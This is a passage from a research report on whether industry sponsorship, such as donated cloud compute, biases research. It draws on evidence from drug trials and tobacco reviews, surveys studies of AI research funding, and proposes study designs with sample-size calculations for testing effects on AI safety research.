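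Compute credits could also make it easier for researchers to move into compute-heavy work. Equipment is part of what keeps biomedical scientists from changing topics, since single instruments often cost more than $100,000. A supplier that provides chips and an engineer's time removes much of that obstacle for a theorist who wants to start running large experiments, but doesn't help an experimenter who wants to learn hardware law.

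Students and other newcomers have less to give up, and a small grant can matter a lot to them. Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The ‘snowball effect’*, interviewed seven alcohol researchers who had accepted industry money early in their careers. The grants were modest, and often little other funding was available. One researcher used a travel grant to present work at a conference that the university would not pay for. Another used industry money to develop an idea that was at too early a stage for the large research councils, then applied to a public body for more.

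All seven researchers said that the funders had not interfered with their research. Yet the first grants led to more grants, publications and invitations. Five of the seven went on to advise industry bodies, usually by sitting on a committee that decided who got the next round of money. Several had first heard of the funder from their doctoral supervisor. None of this required anyone to give up a topic, and a similar network could quite easily form around a cloud company's academic programme.

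The interviews do not show that the network changed what alcohol researchers studied, and Mitchell and McCambridge call for more work on that question. Seven people were recalling decisions from as long ago as 1970, and the paper does not compare them with similar researchers who began without industry money.

### The dispute over academic agendas

What a university or a government should do depends partly on whether sponsors select researchers or redirect them. If suppliers mainly support people whose work already suits the suppliers' interests, funding other people would restore the balance. If gifts change what recipients want to study, the terms of the gifts matter more, and extra money from other sources may not bring those researchers back to their earlier topics.

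Scholars have argued for years about whether ties to industry skew academic agendas. According to Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some studies found that working with companies biases universities towards private needs, while others concluded that commercial ties had not skewed their agendas significantly. Testoni and colleagues object to the methods on both sides, which relied on surveys, interviews and case studies. A researcher may not notice an outside influence, and so may sincerely report that there was none.

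Researchers' opinions on industry's role in setting agendas also tended to match whether they accepted industry funding, according to the University of Sydney's report on the survey and interview studies that Fabbri's group reviewed. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of what alcohol researchers have written on the subject, includes the complaint that industry funds certain kinds of question and neglects many that matter for policy. The review warns that such statements are opinions, not findings.

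To avoid relying on opinions, Testoni and colleagues mapped 95,415 papers from 1999 to 2018 in the 30 most-cited journals in health and biomedicine. Large drug companies were among the 200 institutions that published most, and their direct links to other leading institutions rose from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second. About 40% of the most frequent terms concerned molecules and cells, and 15% concerned cancer. Pathogens accounted for about 1%, and environmental causes of disease were also nearly absent. Testoni and colleagues conclude that drug companies help set the research agenda.

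The map by Testoni and colleagues shows that companies are well connected in a field with a narrow range of topics, but it gives little support for the conclusion that those connections narrowed the range. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, which would raise the share of cancer terms whoever paid for the research. Testoni and colleagues did not examine funding, and when Roche and a university write papers together, the company could be following the university's interests as easily as the reverse.

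*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, which examines US Department of Energy grants, notes that there is little causal evidence on how even public funding affects the direction of research, and that most studies concern health. The table shows how well each method can distinguish between sponsors choosing like-minded researchers and sponsors changing what researchers study.

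| Method | Example | Selection or a change of direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the topics of sponsored papers | The study of Coca-Cola and Mars | Neither. It shows only what the sponsor paid for. |
| Compare sponsored papers with others | *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* | Either could produce the difference. |
| Read companies' internal documents | The tobacco cases | Selection, if the documents explain how the company chose its grants. |
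| Interview researchers | Mitchell and McCambridge | A change of direction, if the researchers noticed it and will admit it. |
| Map the topics of a whole field | Testoni and colleagues | Neither, unless the map includes funding over time. |
| Watch who responds to offers of money | Myers | Both, but he studied a public funder. |

Only Myers observed scientists deciding whether to change topics, and the NIH was not selling them anything. A company's offer might persuade fewer scientists to switch, because some refuse industry money on principle. It might also persuade more, if it came with data, machines or engineers that a public grant could not provide.

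## What sponsorship has done to conclusions and publication

Sponsorship may affect what researchers conclude and publish, as well as what they study. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. Clinical trial reports usually list their funders, and trials of similar treatments tend to measure similar things, so researchers can compare results by funder.

### Sponsored trials and the rest

The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

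Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

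A paper's conclusions can also be more favourable than its results. For example, a trial might find no clear difference between a drug and a placebo, while its summary calls the drug effective and well tolerated. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Only six of the 75 papers examined this, but a mismatch can mislead anyone who reads just the summary.

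Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on several standard checks of medical trials: whether researchers assigned patients at random, hid the assignments from the staff enrolling them, kept track of patients who dropped out, and reported every outcome they measured. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug.

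These checks rely largely on what researchers write about their own methods. In a history of sponsorship bias for the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson describes a trial of the flu drug Tamiflu that its manufacturer, Roche, published as double-blind. Documents for regulators showed that the drug and placebo capsules had caps of different colours, which reviewers could not have learned from the published paper.

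Cochrane found much less evidence about harms. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported them, and the result (a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93) is compatible with a large bias in either direction. This gap matters for AI because much safety research is about harms.

The pattern also appears outside drugs and devices, though not everywhere. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable effect, while seven of the other 19 did. In surgery the evidence is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.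 Only two of the 11 were based on a systematic search for trials.

All these comparisons could mislead, because a company may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, or test its drug against a weak competitor. Sponsored trials would then have more favourable results even if everyone ran and reported them perfectly.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. When Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, it began paying for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. If funding made no difference, a gap at least this wide in Wyeth's favour would arise by chance about one time in eight,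 so this example alone can't settle whether funding affects results.

Oostrom therefore assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all randomised and double-blind. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial or had a tie to one of the authors. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, an average of 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo. In other paroxetine trials the figures were 25% and 23%. The drug's advantage over placebo was 16 percentage points with the sponsor and two without, so Oostrom estimates the sponsor's effect for this comparison at 14 points.

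In 31 of her 42 comparisons of this kind, the drug did better when sponsored. To combine all the trials, she converted their outcomes to a common scale. The average treatment beat the placebo, or the least effective drug if there was no placebo, by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17, about half as much. It also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective treatment in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

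Timing explains little of this effect. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug that did unusually well at first may do less well later, but when Oostrom allowed for the number of years since approval, the effect fell only slightly, to 0.14. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave large trials more weight, which suggests that small trials account for much of the bias. The evidence is weaker for antipsychotics, for which the estimate was about half the overall one and could have been due to chance.

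Oostrom's data also confirm the suspicion about earlier comparisons that companies funded trials of more effective drugs and chose weaker competitors to test them against. A simple count of favourable results by funder therefore mixes real differences between drugs with bias, and a count of favourable safety papers would have the same problem.

### Trials that never appeared

A sponsor can get better results by designing its trials differently or by publishing only some of them. Oostrom found little sign that design was responsible. Among trials comparing the same pair of drugs, sponsored and other trials were similar in size, length, dose and how ill the patients were. The differences she could observe explained about 4% of the sponsor's effect, but that estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. She also had no data on some features that might matter, such as how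 closely doctors monitored patients.

Publication seems to matter much more. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read. The files are unusually complete because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, specify its methods in advance and later hand over the data. The files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

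| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published papers, 94% of the trials appeared successful, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. Eleven trials were published as positive even though the drug had failed on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. Nine of those papers left that outcome out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

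Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. All the trials came from companies seeking approval, so there was no independent group for comparison. Oostrom has such a group, and the comparison suggests that companies withheld trials. A sponsored drug that did one standard deviation better was about 15 percentage points more likely to have its trial published. For drugs whose makers had no part in the trial, the increase was three points and could have been zero. If journals were rejecting disappointing results, better results should have made publication more likely in both groups.

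To estimate how much of the sponsor's effect came from missing trials, Oostrom had to guess how many were missing. She found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and her data contained results for only 23% of them. This suggested that about four trials took place for every one in her data. She then recalculated the effect after adding extra copies of the unpublished trials she had, to stand in for the missing ones.

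Adding unpublished trials reduced the sponsor's effect by about 50% or about 90%, depending on the method. The 90% figure requires counting each known unpublished trial 19 times, which assumes that the missing trials were similar. So it is reasonable to think that publication bias explains a large part of the effect, but the share is uncertain.

### After registration became compulsory

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that, starting in 2005, they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists and, if the entry is detailed enough, which main outcome the researchers planned to measure, though it does not force anyone to publish.

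Oostrom found that the sponsor's effect was about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before the change and about 0.07 in those published afterwards. The effect was close to zero among registered trials, but only 12% of her sample was registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials was of borderline statistical significance.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues also found an improvement when they repeated the comparison with FDA files for four newer antidepressants, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). The share of negative trials that companies reported honestly rose from 11% (by their slightly different count of the older trials) to 47%. The gap between the published effect and the effect in the FDA files fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and to almost nothing when they included only doses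 that the FDA had clearly approved.

Some selective reporting continued. Five negative trials of the drug vilazodone went unpublished. The maker of another drug, desvenlafaxine, published two negative trials in a single paper, which used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out and reported a positive result.

Registration probably helped, but researchers can't separate its effect from other changes. In 2007 a US law began requiring companies to report trial results, and antidepressants were attracting lawsuits and bad publicity. Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved without the new rules. Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remains uncollected. The two lines of evidence also overlap, because Oostrom's data include many of the same antidepressants. All these trials relied on a doctor's rating of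 the patient's mood or behaviour, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test.

### Reviews of passive smoking

A sponsor can also influence how people interpret research that is already public. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 articles from 1980 to 1995 that reviewed existing studies of secondhand smoke. In 37% of the articles, the authors concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written about three-quarters of those.

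BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that 94% of reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. It also misread an odds ratio of 88 as meaning that industry ties made this conclusion 88 times more likely, when the percentages show that it was about seven times as likely. The odds are the number of reviews finding no harm divided by the number finding harm, which was about 16 to 1 for authors with industry ties and about 1 to 7 for the rest. Barnes and Bero calculated the ratio after allowing for the quality of each review, and its confidence interval runs from 16 to 477.

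The gap is still far larger than anything Cochrane found, perhaps partly because reviewers have more freedom than people running trials. Few of these reviews were systematic, so reviewers could largely decide which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Their question also affected cigarette sales in general, rather than one brand's success against another.

The comparison does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because a tobacco company that wanted a reassuring review could look for a scientist who already doubted the danger. That would be another case of industrial selection. In either case, readers would seldom have known who funded an article, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, later wrote in a chapter for the European Environment Agency that the industry suppressed and criticised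 research that did not support its position.

### What carries over to compute gifts

Nobody has compared the conclusions of AI safety papers by who supplied their compute, so any claim about the size of the effect is inferred from other fields. The effect should be weaker for most safety papers than for drug trials, because the papers don't test anything the supplier sells.

Much of the bias in antidepressant trials also seems to have come from companies choosing which of their own trials to release. A supplier of cloud credits can't easily control which results are released unless the terms of the gift give it a right of review.

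Because credits run out, researchers who hope for more may still present an awkward result gently or leave it unpublished. The mismatch that Cochrane found between results and conclusions shows that sponsored papers can be more favourable in their wording than in their data. It is a guess that the hope of renewed credits has this effect on safety researchers, and it seems unlikely to matter much when the awkward result concerns a product that isn't the sponsor's.

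The drug evidence applies much more directly when a study judges something the supplier sells, because the supplier would then prefer a particular answer. Such a study might test whether an intruder can steal a model's weights from an Nvidia chip, whether one AWS customer can read another's data, or whether Google's models help people build weapons. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta applied a stricter statistical test to possible harm from Facebook than to its benefits, which suggests that technology companies can behave much as drug makers have.

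Security research also gives the supplier a legitimate reason to ask for delay. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. This protects users, but a company that also funds the research has more power to extend the delay or argue that the flaw is too minor to report.

The bias might be strongest in studies that compare rival suppliers, such as a ranking of cloud companies by security. Oostrom found that sponsorship added 83% to a drug's average advantage when she compared only industry-funded trials, and 39% when she compared industry-funded trials with independent ones. The first figure is probably larger because two companies with opposite interests bias the results in opposite directions. But the estimates are too imprecise to be sure they differ, and findings from drug trials may not apply to cloud security.

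Research on rules that would limit chip sales is closer to the tobacco case. Someone who asks whether governments could enforce a cap on training, or what chip tracking would cost, has to combine engineering estimates with forecasts and judgements about how people will behave. This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing and weighing the evidence, as there was in the passive smoking reviews. The answer could also affect a supplier's sales to every customer. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs with larger markets, which fits the idea that bias grows with the money at stake, although exaggerated results may also have helped those drugs sell.

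A supplier's sponsorship could therefore plausibly have a strong effect on the conclusions of such policy research, but the evidence is indirect. The tobacco figures come from one industry with an extreme record, and they concern scientists with several kinds of tie, not people who had received only free computing. Computing credits are of little use to someone writing a policy review, so the ties to look for in such reviews are cash grants, consulting work and shares.

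AI safety researchers also lack anything like the FDA's files. A team with plenty of donated compute can train fifty versions of a model and report only the three that behaved most strikingly, and readers can't tell how many were left out. Registering experiments in advance might help, as it seems to have in medicine. Without it, selective reporting will mostly favour whatever makes an impressive paper, and will favour the supplier only when the supplier has a stake in the answer.

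## What has been measured in AI research and how to test safety research

Researchers have measured company funding and access to compute in AI research as a whole, but apparently nobody has sorted safety papers by who paid for them. The existing studies mostly put chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers in one group, and none can show that a gift changed what anyone studied. They can still help in designing a study that could, by giving a rough idea of how much support researchers fail to disclose in their papers and how large the study would have to be.

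### Who funds AI papers

Gnewuch and Ruas found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) that companies funded about one in ten papers at the leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They checked the funding acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the papers, and the rest named no funder.

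The company-funded papers received more citations, with a median of 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are not comparable, because each is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the citation threshold for high impact tends to be higher in a larger group. The threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding.

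The medians are a fairer comparison, but companies may fund people who are already well known. The correlation between type of funding and citations was also weak, at 0.133, so type of funding explains less than 2% of the variation in citations (0.133 squared), not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas state.

They describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that its authors cite other company-funded work. Company-funded authors did this about two percentage points more than the average for all three funding groups, but authors with public funding and authors with none favoured their own group even more. This gives little support to the idea that company money makes research unusually insular.

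Language processing accounted for 31% of company-funded papers and computer vision for 27%, but both are large subfields. Companies funded 11% of language processing papers, the highest share in any subfield but barely above the average. Authors with public or nonprofit funding cited more theoretical work. That fits the suspicion that company money goes to research that needs a lot of compute, although the authors may have had these interests before anyone funded them.

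Gnewuch and Ruas counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as a company, so their figures mix compute suppliers such as Nvidia with AI developers such as Meta. They also relied on authors' funding acknowledgments, which often leave out donated compute.

Other methods give different totals. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched the acknowledgements of papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. About 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers named a company, with no clear trend. This figure may be too high, because the search would also count a paper whose author thanked a friend at Google for comments. Only three of more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

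The share was higher still in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covered 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models. Companies had supported about 29% of the papers whose funders could be classified, and governments about 85%, with some papers supported by both. But only 15% of the papers gave enough information to classify their funders, and authors with a company grant may have been more or less likely than others to mention it.

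Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and could trace the funding of 149. Of these, 77 (52%) had received money from a large technology company at some point in their careers. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

The share was also 58% for professors working on AI of any kind (48 of 83), so the figure for ethicists doesn't suggest that companies seek them out. Abdalla and Abdalla could not trace the funding of another 118 professors, so the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Their list of companies includes Nvidia and Amazon as well as Facebook and OpenAI. They recorded which professors had ties to companies, but not how those ties affected their research.

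### What access to compute has done

Academics' share of compute-intensive research was falling long before the current credit programmes. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic laboratories built about 65% of the notable models that used the most compute for their time in the early 2010s, and about 10% by the early 2020s. Across 25 subfields between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in papers' abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams.

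The list of words also includes ordinary ones such as "size", "days" and "costs", so it is a rough measure of compute. A falling share does not have to mean that academics left a subject, because companies may have entered it faster. The study covers companies' own research, by both suppliers and developers, and shows a correlation. If academics gave up compute-intensive topics because they had no chips, donated compute might partly restore the mix of research they would have chosen, which would complicate tests of the effect of gifts.

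Academics also came to depend on models that AI developers had trained. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model. People at companies wrote about 13% of that year's papers in the field's main archive, but they produced more than three times that share of the models, datasets and results that the 100 papers relied on most. Aitken and colleagues say this does not prove capture, because nobody knows what the researchers would have done without the companies' work. The study also measured reliance on what companies publish, not on compute they give away.

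More compute does not seem to make a paper much more influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from language-processing conferences. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic, year and team size, ten times more capability was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher.

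Industrial selection depends partly on newcomers learning from successful researchers. If extra compute brings few extra citations, donated compute may spread its recipients' methods more slowly than simulations suggest. But Chen and colleagues ranked each paper against others on the same topic, so their main result can't show whether compute-intensive topics as a whole attract more attention. They measured the hardware that authors reported using, whoever supplied it, and they do not claim that the hardware caused the citations.

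Trišović and Sivaloganathan come closest to studying gifts of compute, because they separate company credits from cash and from donated hardware. Besides comparing open and closed models, they checked whether researchers with credits were more likely to use a model or to modify one, and found no sign that they were. But only 940 of the 104,226 papers acknowledged credits, so the study could easily have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

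Trišović and Sivaloganathan report an association between credits and closed models. This is partly a matter of definition, since OpenAI's credits pay only for its own, mostly closed, models. AWS credits can pay for either kind, and the researchers suggest comparing the two. Their sample combines credits from suppliers and from developers. They disclose that they received OpenAI credits and funding from Microsoft.

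### Safety papers by employer

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a study of safety papers by funder. It identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or misinformation.

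The figure for the universities was 6%, so company employment cannot explain most of that gap. Strauss and colleagues also grouped papers by where the authors worked, not by who supported the work, so a Stanford paper whose experiments ran entirely on chips donated by Nvidia would count as academic. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them develop AI, and Google and Microsoft also sell compute.

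### Choosing the papers and tracing the compute

A better test for an effect would follow researchers and count everything they published in, say, the three years after a gift of compute, including papers that made no use of it. Comparing safety papers that acknowledge donated compute with papers that don't would almost guarantee a positive result. Researchers don't acknowledge donated compute in papers that needed no computing, so the supported papers would look compute-intensive even if the gifts had changed nothing.

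The sample of papers should include work outside safety too, since a gift of compute might lead a researcher to enter or leave the field. Researchers would have to look beyond the usual databases. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, and nonprofits often publish only on their own websites. Studies of compute caps may appear in law or economics journals. To test the search, researchers could first list 50 papers that clearly belong in the sample, then count how many of them the search finds.

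Searching acknowledgements alone would find too few recipients. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample, 940 papers, or 0.9%, had credits. At that rate, about 11 of the 1,178 safety papers that Strauss and colleagues found would have them. Safety researchers may well use credits more than other scientists do, but even five times the rate would give only about 50 papers.

It would be more practical to start from the programmes that give compute away and ask for their recipients' names. Lavinda lists several, including the researcher access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, Stanford's grants of Google Cloud credits and the NAIRR pilot. The study should treat credits for using a company's models separately from credits for renting chips, because they support different kinds of work.

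Someone then has to check each paper for other support, including outside the funding section. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) lists a British public funder in its grant information. Its competing interests section discloses that Microsoft gave the Alan Turing Institute $5 million in cloud time, and that the authors used this gift for the article.

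Papers are an even worse guide to how much compute a project used. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' sample gave both the chip model and the number of chips. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more chips than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments left out of the paper, and others had described only their main set-up.

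The study would therefore need to ask researchers how many chip-hours each project used in total, including failed runs, and who supplied the compute. If they don't answer, the study should record "unknown" rather than "no gift".

### Classifying papers without knowing the sponsor

A coder who knows that Nvidia paid for a paper may be quicker to see it as good for chip sales. To prevent this, one team could collect the funding and chip-hour data while another classified the papers from copies without names, employers, acknowledgements or hardware details. The second team would judge only whether the work was scale-compatible, could support limits on compute, or was unclear. Projects would be classed as compute-intensive based on their chip-hours, using a threshold such as 672 GPU-hours.

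A paper's topic does not reliably indicate how many chip-hours the work used. Aitken and colleagues describe interpretability as work that needs little compute. That was often true of the 2022 papers they read, but it may not be true of work on large commercial models.

Two people should classify at least some of the papers independently, so that others can see how far the categories depend on who applies them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

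kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 85% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.7. Chen and colleagues reached 0.94 when coding papers for evidence of GPU use, which is mostly a matter of fact. Coders judging whether a theorem would let AI keep growing should expect to agree less. If kappa came out near 0.4, researchers would need to rewrite the categories before comparing sponsors.

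A language model could make a first pass through thousands of papers, but GPT-4.1-mini, which Trišović and Sivaloganathan used, found only 58% of the true cases in one category. Newer models would probably do better, but they may recognise a well-known paper from their training data and know who wrote it. Human coders can also recognise papers. Both should guess each paper's sponsor after classifying it. If they guess much better than chance, removing the names did not hide the sponsors.

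### Researchers who already needed the compute

People usually apply for compute credits because they have an experiment in mind. Recipients would therefore do more compute-intensive work than other researchers even if the credits had no influence on their choice of topic. Adjusting for field, seniority and past publications would help, but it would not account for plans too recent to show in those publications.

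One way to reduce the problem is to compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out, since both groups wanted the support. The AI Security Institute (AISI) turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted for the Alignment Project. Comparing the topics of the accepted and rejected proposals would show which kinds of project the selectors preferred, and the applicants' later publications would show whether winning had changed their work.

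AISI has published the names of the winners, but a researcher would probably need its help to identify the other 41 and see how close they came. AISI's staff also helped everyone on the shortlist improve their plans, so the funder had already had some influence on the unsuccessful applicants. A larger difficulty is that the project gives cash from many backers as well as compute, so if winners and losers did go on to different work, nobody could say that AWS credits were the reason. The same comparison would be more informative in a supplier's own credit programme, if the supplier agreed to it.

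A ballot, such as the one for the British government's cloud credits, allows a cleaner comparison because it picks winners at random. But the comparison would leave out researchers who never enter because they have no use for cloud computing.

Another design compares the same researchers before and after a gift, which removes lasting differences between people, such as a taste for large experiments. It also needs a comparison group to account for changes in the field. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the typical paper's reported computing capability rose nearly fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because of newer hardware, so almost any researcher would seem to have moved towards compute over those years, even without a gift.

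If recipients' share of compute-intensive papers rises from 45% to 60% after the gift, while the share among similar researchers without one rises from 45% to 55%, the estimated effect is five percentage points, not 15. Papers that appear soon after a gift should not count, because researchers chose their topics before receiving it. Projects in Hao and colleagues' survey took about five months on average, not including any wait for publication. Even with those papers excluded, if a researcher decides in March to start running experiments and applies for credits in April, the change would still look like an effect of the credits.

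Comparing credits with cash would test the main worry most directly. A funder could approve 200 safety researchers on merit, then randomly assign each to receive cloud credits or cash. The people and plans in the two groups would differ only by chance, so if those with credits did more compute-intensive work, the form of the gift would be the likely cause.

The two kinds of gift would have to be worth about the same to the recipients, which means valuing credits below list price. The funder would also have to count everyone in their original group, even a lawyer who received credits and never used them. Otherwise, the credits group would shrink to the people who wanted compute in the first place, and the coin toss would no longer make the groups comparable.

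### How many papers it would take

Suppose half of the papers by unsupported researchers are compute-intensive, and gifts raise the figure to 60%. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. If *p* and *q* are the two shares, the number of papers needed in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

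The 7.84 in the formula comes from the two standards. With shares of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the study needs about 390 papers in each group. If supported papers are scarce, about 240 of them would be enough if the comparison group were four times as large.

The Alignment Project's shortlist is much too small for this. With 60 funded projects, 41 unfunded ones and shares near 50%, the smallest gap that the study would be likely to detect is:

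2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/60 + 1/41)] = 0.28, or 28 percentage points

The study would reliably detect a difference only if the funded group did compute-intensive work 78% of the time, against 50% for the others. If the real gap were ten points, the study would detect it only about one time in six. Even if the two groups came out equal, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 points either way, so the result would not prove that funding had no effect.

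The table applies the same calculation to other designs. It assumes one project per person and, for the ballot, 100 unsuccessful entrants.

| Comparison | Size of the groups | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and unsupported papers | 390 and 390 | 10 points |
| Credits and cash, by coin toss | 100 and 100 | 20 points |
| Alignment Project shortlist | 60 and 41 | 28 points |
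| Winners and losers of a ballot | 20 and 100 | 34 points |
| Only the applicants closest to the cut-off | 20 and 20 | 44 points |

Several papers from one laboratory provide less information than the same number from different laboratories, because colleagues tend to work in similar ways. If each laboratory contributed five papers, and the correlation between papers from the same laboratory were 0.3, the number of papers needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The study would then need about 860 papers in each group, from about 170 laboratories.

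Effects on rare topics are even harder to detect. If 5% of unsupported papers dealt with limits on compute, and gifts cut that share in half, a study would need about 900 papers in each group to detect the change. This is a problem because suppliers have the most money at stake in research on limits. Reading the calls for proposals and the lists of rejected applications may be a better way to examine that question, because a funder's refusal to consider a topic would be visible there without statistics.

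### How the study could mislead

Even with enough papers, errors in the data could hide a real effect or create a false one. Undeclared gifts would obscure a real effect the most. If 30% of the comparison group had received credits without declaring them, a true gap of ten points would shrink to seven, and the study would need nearly 800 papers in each group. The table lists this and other problems, with a check for each.

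| Problem | Effect on the apparent gap | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison group includes undeclared recipients | Smaller | A confidential survey of that group turns up credits |
| Rejected applicants get compute elsewhere | Smaller | Their projects use as many chip-hours as the winners' |
| Recipients were already changing direction | Larger | Their papers had begun to shift before the gift |
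| Coders recognise the papers | Either way | They guess the sponsors better than chance |
| One laboratory writes many of the supported papers | Either way | The result changes a lot without that laboratory |
| The search misses law, economics and hardware journals | Either way | It fails to find papers on the list drawn up beforehand |
| The threshold for compute-intensive work decides the answer | Either way | Halving or doubling 672 GPU-hours reverses the result |
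| Some projects never lead to a paper | Either way | Grant records list projects that have no publication |

A researcher could find a gap, or make one disappear, by trying enough combinations of threshold, period and comparison group. Registering the plan before collecting the data would make that harder. The plan should include reporting both the number and the share of papers of each kind, so that readers can tell added research from displaced research.

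Suppliers could make the work much easier by giving independent researchers their records of who applied for credits, who received them and how much each recipient used. But a supplier that can withdraw those records has some power over the study, much as Meta has over research on Facebook. Researchers would be safer with a written agreement that covered the full records and gave the supplier no say over publication. They can probably also avoid using the supplier's machines, since classifying a few thousand papers takes very little compute.

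## Writing a disclosure rule that covers compute

Such a study would take much less investigation if authors had to report who supplied their compute, how much they received and on what terms. Some existing rules cover part of this. The AI conference NeurIPS requires authors to declare donated chips, but not how many. American funding agencies collect the value of some donations, but don't share it with readers of the research.

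### What current rules require

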